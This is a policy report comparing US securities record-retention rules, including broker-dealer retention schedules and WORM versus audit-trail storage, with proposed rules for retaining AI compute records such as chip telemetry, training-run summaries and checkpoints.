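# Securities record-retention rules as a model for AI compute records

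## What are compute records, and why compare them with securities records?

Record-retention rules require a firm to keep certain documents for a minimum time, so that an inspector or a court can later reconstruct what the firm did. The US securities industry has some of the most detailed rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, specifies which records brokers, auditors and exchanges must keep, for how long and in what form.

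Researchers in AI governance have proposed similar duties for the specialised chips on which companies train and run large AI models. A compute record shows which chips somebody used, when, how heavily, for whom and for what kind of work. Chips are easier to regulate than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, because chips are physical, countable and mostly housed in large data centres. But an inspector can learn little about how chips are used by counting them. As Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two differ at most in code and data. A later inspector can see that difference only if somebody has recorded it.

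### Three kinds of compute record

Chip telemetry is a running series of hardware readings that includes the time, the chip's identifier and its utilization (the share of its capacity in use), and often power draw and network traffic. A run-level summary lists a job's customer, the number of chips it used, the hours they ran and the total number of operations. Training evidence comes from inside a training run and consists of checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts), hyperparameters (the run's settings) and data commitments (cryptographic fingerprints that fix which data were used without disclosing them).

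Telemetry could prove to an auditor that particular chips were busy at particular times, and it supports an informed guess at the kind of work. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expect a very large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant throughput, with regular communication between machines and little internet traffic. They cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. They doubt that such results would carry over to a commercial data centre, because researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, on a small number of hardware configurations. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

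Power readings alone can sometimes reveal AI training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training iterations in the electricity use of a whole facility. On simulated data, with an operator who made no attempt to hide, their method caught at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, provided the meter took at least two readings a second. The sampling rate therefore matters when drafting a retention rule, because a firm that kept only hourly averages would lose the rhythm this method relies on.

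Telemetry is less useful for estimating how much computation was done. Utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the workload, hardware and implementation, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements.

Quantity is the business of the run-level summary. Regulators who want to single out the largest training runs can set a threshold in FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a chip). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula that a cloud provider would apply to each customer:

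Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

A customer that runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days at 40% utilization performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip count and the hours come from billing data, which Heim and colleagues consider highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Utilization has to come from telemetry. If the provider has deleted the telemetry, an auditor can still calculate an upper bound of 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP by assuming 100% utilization, but could not tell from that bound whether the customer had crossed a reporting threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues also propose that providers report totals, supported by billing and utilization records, twice a year to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency.

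Even an accurate total doesn't show how the customer used the chips. The same chips over the same months could have trained one large model, trained several small ones or served a finished model to users. Baker and colleagues suggest a reconciliation much like an accountant's. The auditor divides the declared operations by the number one chip can do in an hour at a realistic efficiency, then compares the resulting chip-hours with the metered total. In the example above, the declared 3.1 × 10^25 operations would take 21.6 million chip-hours. If the meters had counted 30 million, the operator would have to account for the other 8.4 million. The test needs both records from the same period, so if a rule let one be discarded early, the other could no longer be checked against it.

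Only training evidence can show what data went into a run, how much of the training used a given method, and how the resulting model performs on an agreed test. An auditor checks this evidence by repeating part of the training, a procedure Shavit takes from earlier work on "proof of learning". The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches of data for the recorded number of steps, and measures how far the resulting weights are from those in the next checkpoint. Hardware noise rules out an exact match, so the auditor accepts any distance below a small tolerance. Other researchers have since constructed false training histories that pass the original version of this check, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem.

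*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) separates two properties that matter for a comparison with securities law: whether the stored checkpoints and other data still match what the training produced, and whether the computation was done honestly in the first place. An auditor can check the first by comparing hashes, short strings computed from a file that change if the file changes. A retention rule can help a lot with the first property but not much with the second, because a record that was false when it was created can be stored unaltered for years.

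Checkpoints are also bulky, at perhaps terabytes each, and a developer will guard them closely, since a checkpoint is a copy of the model.

### Proposals for keeping them

Shavit made an early and unusually complete proposal for monitoring training runs. At random moments, firmware on each chip would save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and a hash of it. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in false weights just before each snapshot. The developer would keep a "training transcript" of each run's data, hyperparameters and checkpoints, which an inspector could use to confirm where a snapshot came from. Inspectors would use a directory of chip owners to find out which chips exist, and would examine a random sample of them.

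Inspectors can detect a training run by checking a small sample of a company's chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and spreads a run of about 10^25 FLOP over a year, which on Shavit's assumptions occupies only 314 of them. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 314 will hold at least one snapshot from any given 30 days. A chip drawn at random from the 100,000 therefore has roughly a 0.3% chance of exposing the run, and inspecting 771 chips over the year gives a 90% chance of finding it at least once. But when Shavit wrote, many of the chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and there was no straightforward way to tell a training job from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to stay exempt.

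Heim and colleagues propose a scheme that needs less new technology. Cloud providers would keep the records because, the paper argues, they already collect most of what a regulator would want when they handle billing, maintenance and fraud detection. The records would show governments where AI development is heading, tie accounts to real legal entities, and help investigators attribute responsibility after an incident. The scheme covers run-level summaries and much telemetry, but largely leaves out training evidence, because providers' systems are designed so that they usually cannot inspect or retain a customer's code, data or hyperparameters. Companies that run their own data centres would also have to keep records, even for internal use. Heim and colleagues built their case study on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the US part of the plan has lost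 its legal basis.

Three surveys from 2025 differ on how much an outsider could verify now. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute and its division between training and use as verifiable today or soon. It recommends starting with cryptographic audit trails, self-reporting or both, because sophisticated on-chip methods would take a few years to spread. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate international rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if states adopted them today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues describe six independent layers of verification, from chip security features to whistleblower programmes, but add that many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not faced a serious attack. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually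 Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this gap with a way to produce raw evidence of a declared cluster's activity, but it does not cover the search for undeclared clusters.

These assessments differ largely because they assume different opponents. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume hard conditions, including treaties that cover the secret work of militaries and intelligence agencies. A national regulator overseeing companies on its own territory has an easier task, because it can demand documents, question employees and seek fines or prison sentences. Partly for this reason, Shavit treats domestic and international oversight as separate settings, and gives financial record-keeping as an example of what governments already require at home. Securities rules are a model for the domestic setting, since they presuppose a state that can punish the record keeper.

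Earlier work has suggested borrowing from finance, but only briefly. The closest precedent is a sentence in which Heim and colleagues liken compute records to mandatory record keeping in the financial and telecommunications industries, citing the SEC's 2003 rule on the retention of audit records. They recommend "careful legislation" but do not use the SEC's rules to work out its terms, so this report has to build its detailed comparison from the securities rules themselves.

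### The parts of a retention rule

Any retention rule, for stock orders or for chips, has to settle seven things.

| Part of the rule | The choice it poses for compute records |
|---|---|
| What the holder keeps | Telemetry (and at what sampling rate), run-level summaries, training evidence, or some mixture |
| Who keeps it | The AI developer, the cloud provider or an outside body |
| Starting event | Creation of the record, end of the training run, or release of the model |
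| How long | A fixed number of years, perhaps different for each kind of record |
| In what form | Full or condensed; impossible to alter, or merely tamper-evident, so that an alteration shows |
| How fast the holder must produce it | Minutes or weeks, which decides whether cheap, slow storage will do |
| Penalty | Fines, criminal charges or loss of access to chips |

The retention period is the minimum time a holder must keep a record, counted from a specified event. The choice of event can matter as much as the number of years. Suppose a developer begins a training run in January 2027 and releases the model in January 2028. If a three-year period runs from each record's creation, the developer may delete the first telemetry in January 2030, only two years after release. If the period runs from release, the developer must keep all the run's records until January 2031.

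The limitation period, which is separate from the retention period, is the time after a violation within which the authorities may bring a case. If the retention period is shorter, a firm can lawfully destroy the evidence while prosecution is still possible. If it is much longer, the firm pays to store records that may no longer support a charge, although they can still help investigators understand an accident. Under Shavit's proposal, the developer keeps its checkpoints until the inspector has examined them, rather than for a fixed number of years. This works only if inspectors come regularly.

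### Three securities mandates

The securities rules differ most usefully in the relation between the person under suspicion and the person who holds the records.

SEC Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, which are SEC-registered firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. A broker-dealer holds its own records, but the firm or its staff are often the suspects. The firm may have cheated a customer, or a trader may have hidden a loss. Since the holder may have a motive to tamper with the records, the rule regulates the storage system as well as the contents. An AI developer that logs its own training runs could have the same motive.

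The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents. Under the Act and its implementing rules, auditors of public companies must keep their workpapers for seven years. These papers record the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. The auditor that holds them is a separate firm from the audited company, which would be the first suspected of wrongdoing. But the auditor is not fully independent, because the client pays it and the workpapers may show that its audit was careless. A cloud provider that holds records of a large customer's chip use would have a similar conflict of interest.

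The Consolidated Audit Trail is a central database of orders, quotes and trades in US stocks and listed options. Brokers and exchanges submit the data, and the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, run the system under SEC oversight. The typical suspect manipulates prices through several brokers and exchanges, so no single firm's files show the whole scheme. Heim and colleagues foresee that an AI developer could similarly split a training run among several cloud providers to keep each part out of the regulator's sight. They call for standardised reporting that a regulator could aggregate across providers.

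## What must a broker-dealer keep, and for how long?

Two SEC rules, both published in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, set out a broker-dealer's record-keeping duty. Rule 17a-3, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, lists the records a firm must create and what each must show. Rule 17a-4, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets the retention periods, mostly by citing paragraph numbers in Rule 17a-3.

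Rule 17a-4 also requires a firm to keep documents that no rule requires it to create, such as emails about its business, contracts and bank statements. Rule 17a-3, by contrast, requires a firm to create a record of each customer order, so a firm that takes an order and writes nothing down has broken the rule even though it has destroyed nothing. Compute records divide in much the same way. A rule need only require cloud providers to keep the billing data they already hold, but it would have to require the creation of Shavit's weight snapshots.

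### The retention schedule

The letters in the table refer to paragraphs of Rule 17a-4.

| Minimum period | Starting event | Main records | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | None stated | Blotters (daily lists of all trades and cash movements); general ledgers; customer account ledgers; the securities record, which shows who holds what; lists of staff who can explain the records | (a) |
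| Three years | None stated | Order tickets; trade confirmations; communications; customer complaints; trial balances and capital calculations; bank statements; written agreements | (b) |
| Six years | Closing of the account | Terms on which the customer opened and maintained the account | (c) |
| Six years | Closing of the account or, if earlier, the date the firm collected, provided, replaced or updated the information | Customer's personal and financial profile; information behind recommendations to retail customers | (e)(5) |
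| Three years | End of the person's employment or other connection with the firm | Job applications with disciplinary history; fingerprint records | (e)(1), (e)(2) |
| Three years | End of the document's use | Compliance manuals; descriptions of risk controls | (e)(7), (e)(9) |
| Eighteen months | Date of the report | Reports that review customer accounts for unusual activity | (e)(8) |
| Life of the firm and any successor | Not applicable | Articles of incorporation, minute books, stock certificate books, registration forms | (d) |

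Firms must keep records in the two largest classes, (a) and (b), for at least six and three years respectively. The rule doesn't say when the period starts, but the natural reading is the day the firm makes or receives the record. For some other records, the period starts later. For example, a firm must keep a compliance manual for three years after it stops using the manual. If it uses a manual from 2020 to 2030, it must keep it until 2033, so an examiner looking into conduct in 2029 can still see what instructions the staff had.

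A firm does not have to store the eighteen-month reports if it can regenerate them promptly on request. If its computer system has changed since the original report, it must explain the changes that affected the report. If the new system cannot reproduce the report in any format, the firm must provide the parameters it originally used. A compute rule could treat run-level summaries the same way, since a provider can recalculate them as long as it keeps the billing data and telemetry.

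A firm that introduces customers to a clearing broker, which settles the trades and carries the accounts, does not have to duplicate the transaction records that the clearing broker makes and keeps. If a firm leaves the business, it must still keep its records until their retention periods end.

### Access and production

For classes (a) and (b), the firm must keep the record "in an easily accessible place" for the first two years. The rule does not define the phrase, but FINRA interprets it in *Records to Be Preserved by Certain Exchange Members, Brokers and Dealers* (2014) as allowing a firm to leave records at the originating branch if it agrees to send them to its main office on request. For some records, including order tickets and communications, paragraph (l) also requires the firm to keep the most recent two years of records at the office they relate to, unless it chooses to produce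 them promptly at that office or at a place agreed with the examiner.

The two-year line makes most sense for paper, which a firm can move to a warehouse in the third year. It gives much less relief to a firm with electronic records, because paragraph (f) requires the firm to be ready "at all times" to provide any stored record, and to provide it "immediately", with no exception for older files. Paragraph (j), which covers records in every medium, requires a firm to "furnish promptly" legible, true, complete and current copies to the SEC's representatives. The rule doesn't define "immediately" or "promptly" in hours or days. The choice between the two words could be expensive for an AI company, because the cheapest storage tiers can take hours to return a file. If a rule for compute records copied "immediately", it would be unclear whether a company could use those tiers even for telemetry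 that nobody had asked about in years.

Examiners also need help reading the records. Rule 17a-3 requires each office to list the people there who can explain its records "without delay", and the firm must keep this list for six years. Chip telemetry would need a similar list, since utilization figures mean little to an outsider who doesn't know how the operator labels its machines and jobs.

### One order, from email to destruction

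Suppose a customer opens an account on 11 January 2027 at a firm that carries its own accounts. On Monday 1 March she emails her broker to buy 100 shares. The firm executes the order and sends her a confirmation the same day, and the trade settles on 2 March. She closes the account on 28 June 2030. As far as Rule 17a-4 is concerned, the firm may destroy the resulting records on these dates:

| Record | Earliest destruction |
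|---|---|
| The customer's email | 1 March 2030 |
| Order ticket, with the terms of the order and the times the firm received it and sent it for execution | 1 March 2030 |
| Copy of the confirmation | 1 March 2030 |
| Entry in the list of trades that count towards the broker's pay | 1 March 2030 |
| Blotter entry | 1 March 2033 |
| Entry in the customer's ledger account | 1 March 2033 |
| Entry in the securities record | 2 March 2033 |
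| Terms of the account | 28 June 2036 |
| Customer's profile, if never updated | 11 January 2033 or 28 June 2036 |

The profile has two possible dates because the rule is badly worded. Paragraph (e)(5) counts six years from the earlier of the account's closing and the date the firm "collected, provided, replaced, or updated" the information. A firm always collects a profile before it closes the account, so on a literal reading the closing date would never matter. The SEC's summary of the provision omits "collected" and "provided" and gives the 2036 date. A cautious firm would keep the profile until then.

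The schedule requires firms to keep bookkeeping records for twice as long as evidence of how people behaved. If the customer complains in April 2030 that the firm delayed her order while the price rose, the blotter will show the account, security, price, trade date and other party. For ordinary shares, it need not show the time. The firm could lawfully have destroyed the order ticket, which recorded the times, and the email containing her instructions a month earlier.

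A compute rule that required run-level summaries to be kept for six years but telemetry for only three would leave the same gap, because after the third year an auditor could no longer check the summaries against the telemetry.

### Where the periods came from

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires firms to keep records "for prescribed periods" and leaves the SEC to set their length. The SEC filed its *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to estimate and justify the paperwork they impose. The statement dates both rules to 1940 but does not explain how the Commission arrived at three and six years.

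The SEC explains the longer periods in the filing because federal paperwork guidelines call for a justification when an agency makes anyone keep records for more than three years. It says that regulators need enough time for thorough inspections and investigations, since budget constraints limit them to examining firms and offices periodically. It also says that some documents, such as articles of incorporation, do not go out of date.

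Both reasons are sensible, but the SEC offers no data to support them. It does not report how many years usually pass between examinations, or how often investigators have needed a record in its fifth or sixth year. The argument about examination intervals also doesn't explain why a firm should keep an order ticket for half as long as a blotter entry for the same trade. The SEC doesn't separately justify the three-year class, as it falls within the guideline. A drafter of compute rules who borrowed these periods would therefore be adopting a convention that regulators and firms have lived with for decades.

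### Hours and storage costs

In the same filing, the SEC estimates that the average broker-dealer spends 254 hours a year preserving the records that every firm must keep, and $5,000 a year storing them. It counted 3,298 registered firms in August 2025, for an industry total of 837,692 hours and $16.5 million a year. The SEC based the storage estimate on conversations with people in the industry and on its own experience. That estimate excludes the cost of special storage formats, which the filing counts separately.

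Recordkeeping takes much more time at firms with retail customers. The SEC estimates that each of these 2,424 firms spends an additional 1,623 hours a year, almost entirely because it allows 40 seconds for each of the firm's roughly 147,500 customer records. That brings the firm's total to 1,877 hours, slightly more than the 1,800 hours the SEC assumes one employee works in a year. At the SEC's rate of $78 an hour for a compliance clerk, this costs about $146,000. The per-firm figures are safer to use than the filing's grand total of 9,983,015 hours, which is about double the sum of the individual items in the filing.

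The industry reports far higher costs than the SEC estimates. SIFMA, the main trade association for broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, surveyed its members and sent the SEC the results in *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026). Broker-dealers reported spending between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storing communications alone. The firm at the top of that range spends more than twice the SEC's estimate for document storage across the entire industry.

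Part of the gap comes from differences in firm size. About three-quarters of registered broker-dealers have total assets of $10 million or less, which pulls the SEC's average down, while SIFMA's respondents included firms with more than 20,000 employees. SIFMA's survey was also small and informal, and SIFMA does not give the number of respondents. At least one of its totals is wrong, since 28 million messages on a typical weekday come to roughly 7 billion a year and the letter gives "over 1 trillion."

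Even so, the SEC's $5,000 figure cannot describe a large firm. Firms also keep far more than the rule requires. In the survey, 44% said they had never permanently deleted communications they had judged unnecessary to keep, even where they had a document-destruction policy. SIFMA blames the rule's vague scope and fear of enforcement. If that is right, the official retention period is a poor guide to the eventual cost, because a company that is unsure what counts as a record will keep everything indefinitely. An AI developer unsure whether debugging logs counted as compute records would probably do the same.

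### The request for a narrower rule

On 15 October 2025, SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025) asked the SEC to rewrite the communications provisions. The request followed more than 90 SEC cases over "off-channel" messages, which are business messages that staff sent on apps their firms did not archive.

Rule 17a-4 now covers all communications relating to a firm's "business as such", including internal ones. SIFMA proposes limiting this to messages substantively about dealing in securities. The rule would cover messages exchanged with customers or other dealers by staff who must register with FINRA or another self-regulatory organization, and internal messages sent to more than one such staff member. It would exclude administrative messages, emoji reactions, text in shared documents and automated meeting transcripts. SIFMA also asks the SEC to exclude anything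 typed into or produced by an AI tool. Under its proposal, a firm with reasonable retention policies would not violate the rule by losing a message.

SIFMA also wants a single three-year retention period for communications. Broker-dealers already have three years, so the change would shorten the period only for investment advisers, who must keep their communications for five years from the end of the fiscal year of the last entry. Many companies are registered as both and cannot easily separate the two sets of messages, so they keep everything for the longer period. Finally, SIFMA wants to drop the requirement that an outside company storing a broker-dealer's records promise the SEC access to them. Cloud providers often can't open their customers' files, and some refuse to sign such a promise.

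There are good reasons to narrow the duty. SIFMA points out that the SEC never required firms to record ordinary phone calls, and that many text messages now take the place of brief calls. In its 2026 survey, members estimated that limiting the duty to messages to or from registered staff would cut the volume by 15–45%, and that cutting advisers' retention from six years, their usual practice, to three would save up to half of their annual costs.

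However, the draft would exempt some of the messages an investigator would most want. It counts internal messages only when they go to several registered people, so a firm would not have to keep a note from one trader to one colleague. The exclusion for AI tools would also cover more records as staff moved more of their work into those tools. SIFMA complains that the off-channel cases uncovered no violations beyond the missing records, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can know what the lost messages would have shown. The SEC defends the rule on the same grounds in its 2025 filing, arguing that without a duty to preserve records, it could not determine whether a firm that kept nothing had obeyed the other rules. A defence based on reasonable policies would be fairer to careful firms, but it would not give examiners the missing messages.

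Neither SIFMA nor the SEC gives figures to support its position on how long records should be kept. SIFMA calls three years "demonstrably" sufficient for examinations and investigations, while the SEC bases its argument on how infrequent examinations are.

The SEC's 2026 rulemaking agenda, released on 7 July, includes a record-keeping clarification for broker-dealers, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC's 2026 Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) connects to the off-channel cases. The SEC planned to propose the changes in October, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Advisors, Take Note* (2026). National Law Review's *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* reports that a companion item for advisers concerns the "appropriate scope" of their rule and the burden of electronic communications. Business Law Today's *Current Month (July 2026)* (2026) also lists amendments to broker-dealers' financial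 responsibility and record-keeping rules under the agenda's crypto heading, and these may be a separate project.

News coverage up to 20 November 2026 mentions no proposal on communications, so the SEC appears to have missed its October target. Until the SEC adopts a change, broker-dealers must still keep their business communications for three years under the existing rule.

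## How does the SEC stop stored records from being altered?

A firm that must keep an order ticket for three years could still evade the rule by editing the ticket, so paragraph (f) of Rule 17a-4 sets conditions for any electronic system that holds required records. From 1997 to the end of 2022, firms had to store electronic records in WORM ("write once, read many") form, which prevents anyone from rewriting or erasing a record during its retention period. Since January 2023, they have also been able to use the audit-trail alternative, which allows changes to a record if the system logs each change and can recreate the original.

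### From optical disks to retention locks

The WORM requirement dates from *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers* (SEC, 1997), which allowed firms to move their records from paper and microfilm to electronic media. The media had to preserve records "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". Optical disks did this physically. In the type that the SEC first described, a laser burned a permanent pattern into a metallic film. The SEC had proposed in 1993 to allow only optical disks, but the industry asked for optical tape and other media too, so the final rule allowed any electronic medium that met the standard.

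The SEC worried about handwritten records because a disk holds only an image of the page, and forged or altered handwriting is harder to spot in an image than on paper. It accepted the risk because microfilm had the same weakness and had caused few problems since 1970.

Magnetic disks are rewriteable, so vendors added a retention lock. The system stores an expiry date with each record and blocks any change or deletion before that date. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted such systems, provided that the lock was built into the hardware and software and could not be switched off. In 2019 the SEC added that software alone could provide the lock. Industry analyst Peter Gerr said in Enterprise Storage Forum's *Financial Services Firms Pioneer Compliant Storage* that his company may have underestimated how quickly financial firms would adopt disk-based write-once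 storage.

The SEC rejected systems that only reduce the risk of alteration. Passwords and approval procedures don't qualify, because somebody with the right password can still overwrite the record. A digital "finger print" calculated from the record's contents doesn't qualify either, because it would reveal a change but wouldn't preserve the original.

Retention locks must also be set correctly. If a clerk gives an order ticket from March 2027 an expiry date in 2028 instead of 2030, the lock will release it two years early. The SEC therefore expects senior management to approve the configuration, and recommends that the system default to permanently keeping any record entered without a retention period. The firm must also be able to extend the lock, for example when it receives a subpoena. Keeping records permanently by default costs little for emails but could be expensive for an AI developer's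 checkpoints.

### The second archive

A broker-dealer's working systems change with every trade, so they cannot run on storage that forbids changes. Many firms therefore copied their records to a separate WORM archive used only for compliance. *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (SEC, 2022), the release that adopted the audit-trail alternative, cites firms' comments about these archives. American Funds Distributors wrote that it transferred records from the systems its staff used to a less convenient one. Fidelity wrote that WORM records were hard to search, so examiners usually asked for customised extracts from the working systems.

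The SEC agreed that its staff rarely asked for the WORM copy except when they suspected that someone had altered a record. That exception weakens the industry's case a little, because an archive that examiners seldom open may still deter tampering. But the archive was an expensive deterrent if a firm could get the same protection from a system it already ran.

In 2017 SIFMA and four other trade associations petitioned the SEC to replace WORM with a general duty to have "appropriate systems and controls", as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and swaps, had done that year. The SEC refused because it wanted to require a specific result that an examiner could test, which was that the firm can produce the original version of a changed or deleted record. It also thought that such a duty might add nothing, because a firm that must produce its records for several years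 already needs controls good enough to preserve them.

The Financial Services Institute, one of the petitioners, objected that an audit-trail requirement would still dictate technology and hold back new methods. The SEC's version does prescribe what the system must log, but it lets the firm decide how to build the system. For compute records, requiring a testable result seems better than requiring "appropriate" controls. A regulator may know much less than the company about the company's systems, and the company would probably have more engineers to argue that its controls were appropriate.

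### The audit-trail alternative

The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, lists what the system must keep for as long as the record itself:

1. every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it;
2. the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted the record;
3. the identity of the person who did so, if a person was involved;
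4. any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original.

A user number is enough for the third item if the firm can trace it to a name. The words "if a person was involved" allow for automated processes, which make many of the changes in a modern trading system. The SEC added this qualification after National Regulatory Services, a compliance consultancy, pointed out that there is often nobody to name.

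The rule does not prescribe how to recreate the original record. A system might save the old value whenever somebody changes a field, then work backwards from the current record. Or it might save a complete copy of each version, which takes more space but makes retrieval simpler. When somebody deletes a record, the system has to log the deletion and keep the contents so that the original can be recreated.

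The proposed rule would have required firms to be able to recreate "interim iterations" too. Commenters asked whether this covered drafts and the running updates to a blotter. The SEC deleted the phrase and explained that the audit trail applies only to the final records its rules require. A blotter may update thousands of times a day, but Rule 17a-3 requires a daily record, so logging starts with the daily version.

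The exclusion for drafts does limited harm in the securities industry because each order also has its own ticket, which is a required record. It could do more harm in a compute rule that required cloud providers to keep only a summary of each training run. Everything before the finished summary would count as a draft, so a provider could lower the utilization figure before finishing the summary, and the audit trail would not show the change. To prevent this, the law would have to make the telemetry a required record from the moment the system creates it.

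Firms may also combine the methods. The SEC suggests that WORM may suit emails, which don't change once sent, while an audit trail covers records in constantly updated systems. By the same reasoning, WORM would suit chip telemetry, since a reading of a chip's utilization at noon never needs updating. If the sensor was faulty, the operator can add a correction as a new entry. An audit trail would fit billing records better, since a provider may revise them after a dispute.

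### An altered order ticket

Suppose the customer from the previous section places her order for 100 shares at 10:02 on 1 March 2027, but the firm doesn't send it for execution until 10:47, after the price has risen. She complains on 14 April. That afternoon, a manager changes the time of receipt on the order ticket to 10:44 to hide the delay.

If the firm uses WORM, the manager can change the ticket in the working system but not the copy in the archive. An examiner who obtains both copies will see 10:44 on one and 10:02 on the other. The difference proves that somebody changed the ticket, but it may not show who did it or when. An examiner can find the change this way only if the firm archived the ticket before the manager altered it. If the firm archives its tickets each night and the manager changed the time on the afternoon of the trade, the archive will contain only the false time.

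Under the audit-trail alternative, the firm has one ticket, which now reads 10:44, and a log. The log records that at 16:20 on 14 April, user 3187 changed the time of receipt from 10:02 to 10:44. The system can recreate the original by restoring 10:02 on the current ticket. The examiner learns what was changed, when, and from whose account, which is more than the WORM archive offers. If the manager had deleted the whole ticket, the system would have to recreate it from the log.

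An examiner who is not suspicious could miss the change under either method. Staff normally take records from the working system, and the SEC says a firm must hand over the audit trail only if staff ask for it. An examiner who requested only the ticket would see 10:44. In this case, the customer's complaint gives the examiner a reason to look further. With chip telemetry, there is no customer to complain about an altered record, so an inspector would do better to check the logs of a random sample of records than to wait for a reason to suspect one.

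### Getting the records out

The 2022 amendments also changed how firms check, copy and produce their electronic records. The system must automatically verify that it stores and retains records completely and accurately. This check would catch a ticket that lost a field while being stored, but not one that already had a false time when it was stored.

Since 1997, the SEC had required firms to store a duplicate of each record separately. It proposed to require a complete backup system instead. Microsoft and SIFMA replied that firms could protect against a failure in other ways, so the SEC lets a firm choose between a backup system and another form of redundancy that gives at least as much access. It sets no minimum distance between the copies, although it notes that they may need to be in different places to survive a natural disaster or a power cut.

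Firms must be able to produce records both in a form people can read and in a common electronic format that a computer can search and sort. National Regulatory Services thought either format would be enough. The SEC insisted on both because an examiner can't easily search a printed copy of a huge spreadsheet, while a single document may be easiest to read on paper. Chip logs would have far more rows than most spreadsheets, so a compute rule would need the electronic format at least as much.

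Firms no longer have to notify their examining authority, usually FINRA, before they adopt an electronic system. The 1997 rule required 90 days' notice for anything other than optical disks, along with a statement from the firm, the vendor or another expert that the system met the conditions. Examiners had little experience of electronic records in 1997. By 2022 about 95% of broker-dealers kept them, and no commenter opposed dropping the notice requirement. A regulator of AI companies would start nearer to the SEC's position in 1997, so advance notice might help it learn what systems the companies use. It could drop the requirement later.

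The requirement to promise regulators access was more controversial. Under the 1997 rule, a firm that kept any of its records only in electronic form needed an outside party that could download them and that promised regulators in writing to do so if the firm failed to. Firms complained that giving an outsider access to customer data increased the risk of leaks and cyberattacks. In 2021 the SEC proposed that a senior officer of the firm make the promise instead.

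FINRA objected that it would lose a way to get records from a firm that refused to cooperate. NCC Group also objected, arguing that independent access encouraged firms to cooperate. The SEC decided to let firms either use an unaffiliated third party or designate an executive officer, who must be a member of senior management. The executive can appoint up to two other employees to act when the executive is unavailable, and up to three specialists for technical work, but remains responsible for the promise.

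Having an executive rather than an outsider provide access to the records is safer for customer data and gives the regulator a named person to hold accountable. But it is less reliable when the regulator most needs access, because the executive may be helping to hide the records. The trade-off would be greater for an AI developer if the outsider could download its checkpoints.

Under paragraph (i), an outside company that holds a firm's records must separately promise to let regulators examine them and to supply copies. SIFMA now wants this requirement removed. Some objected that cloud providers often can't open their customers' files. The SEC answered that a provider can still block access to its own servers, but it wrote an alternative promise for such providers. In it, the provider acknowledges that the records belong to the broker-dealer, and agrees to help regulators reach them as far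 as it can and not to obstruct them. A provider can use this alternative only if the broker-dealer can open the records without any action by the provider. If the provider has to decrypt the files first, it must make the traditional promise.

The SEC also says that a contract may not let a provider withhold or delete required records because the customer hasn't paid. FINRA had found contracts that allowed this. A compute rule would need a similar ban, since a failing AI company might stop paying for storage shortly before investigators wanted its logs.

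### Estimated costs and savings

The SEC estimated that a large broker-dealer, meaning one with total assets of at least $10 million, would pay $10 million to build a WORM system and $1.2 million a year to maintain it. It estimated that an audit-trail system would cost a tenth as much. It expected most firms to keep what they had or adapt their working systems, and only 100 to build something new.

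| New system | Firms expected to build | Initial cost per firm | Annual cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail, large firm | 20 | $1,000,000 | $120,000 |
| Backup for it | 20 | $250,000 | $30,000 |
| Audit trail, small firm | 80 | $100,000 | $12,000 |
| Backup for it | 80 | $25,000 | $3,000 |

These costs total $35 million at the outset and $4.2 million a year across the industry. The new promises of access add about $1.7 million a year, at one hour per firm. The cloud providers' promises add a one-time cost of about $500,000, split evenly between the providers and their customers.

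The SEC expects the largest saving to come from firms closing their second archive, but it gives no total because it doesn't know how many firms run one. The smaller savings include $136,828 a year from ending advance notice, and up to $5,000 a year for each firm that stops paying a third party to make the access promise.

By the same estimates, a large broker-dealer that spends $1.25 million on an audit-trail system with a backup, and then closes its WORM archive, would cut its annual maintenance from $1.2 million to $150,000. It would recover the initial cost in roughly 14 months. A firm whose working system already qualified would have almost no initial cost to recover.

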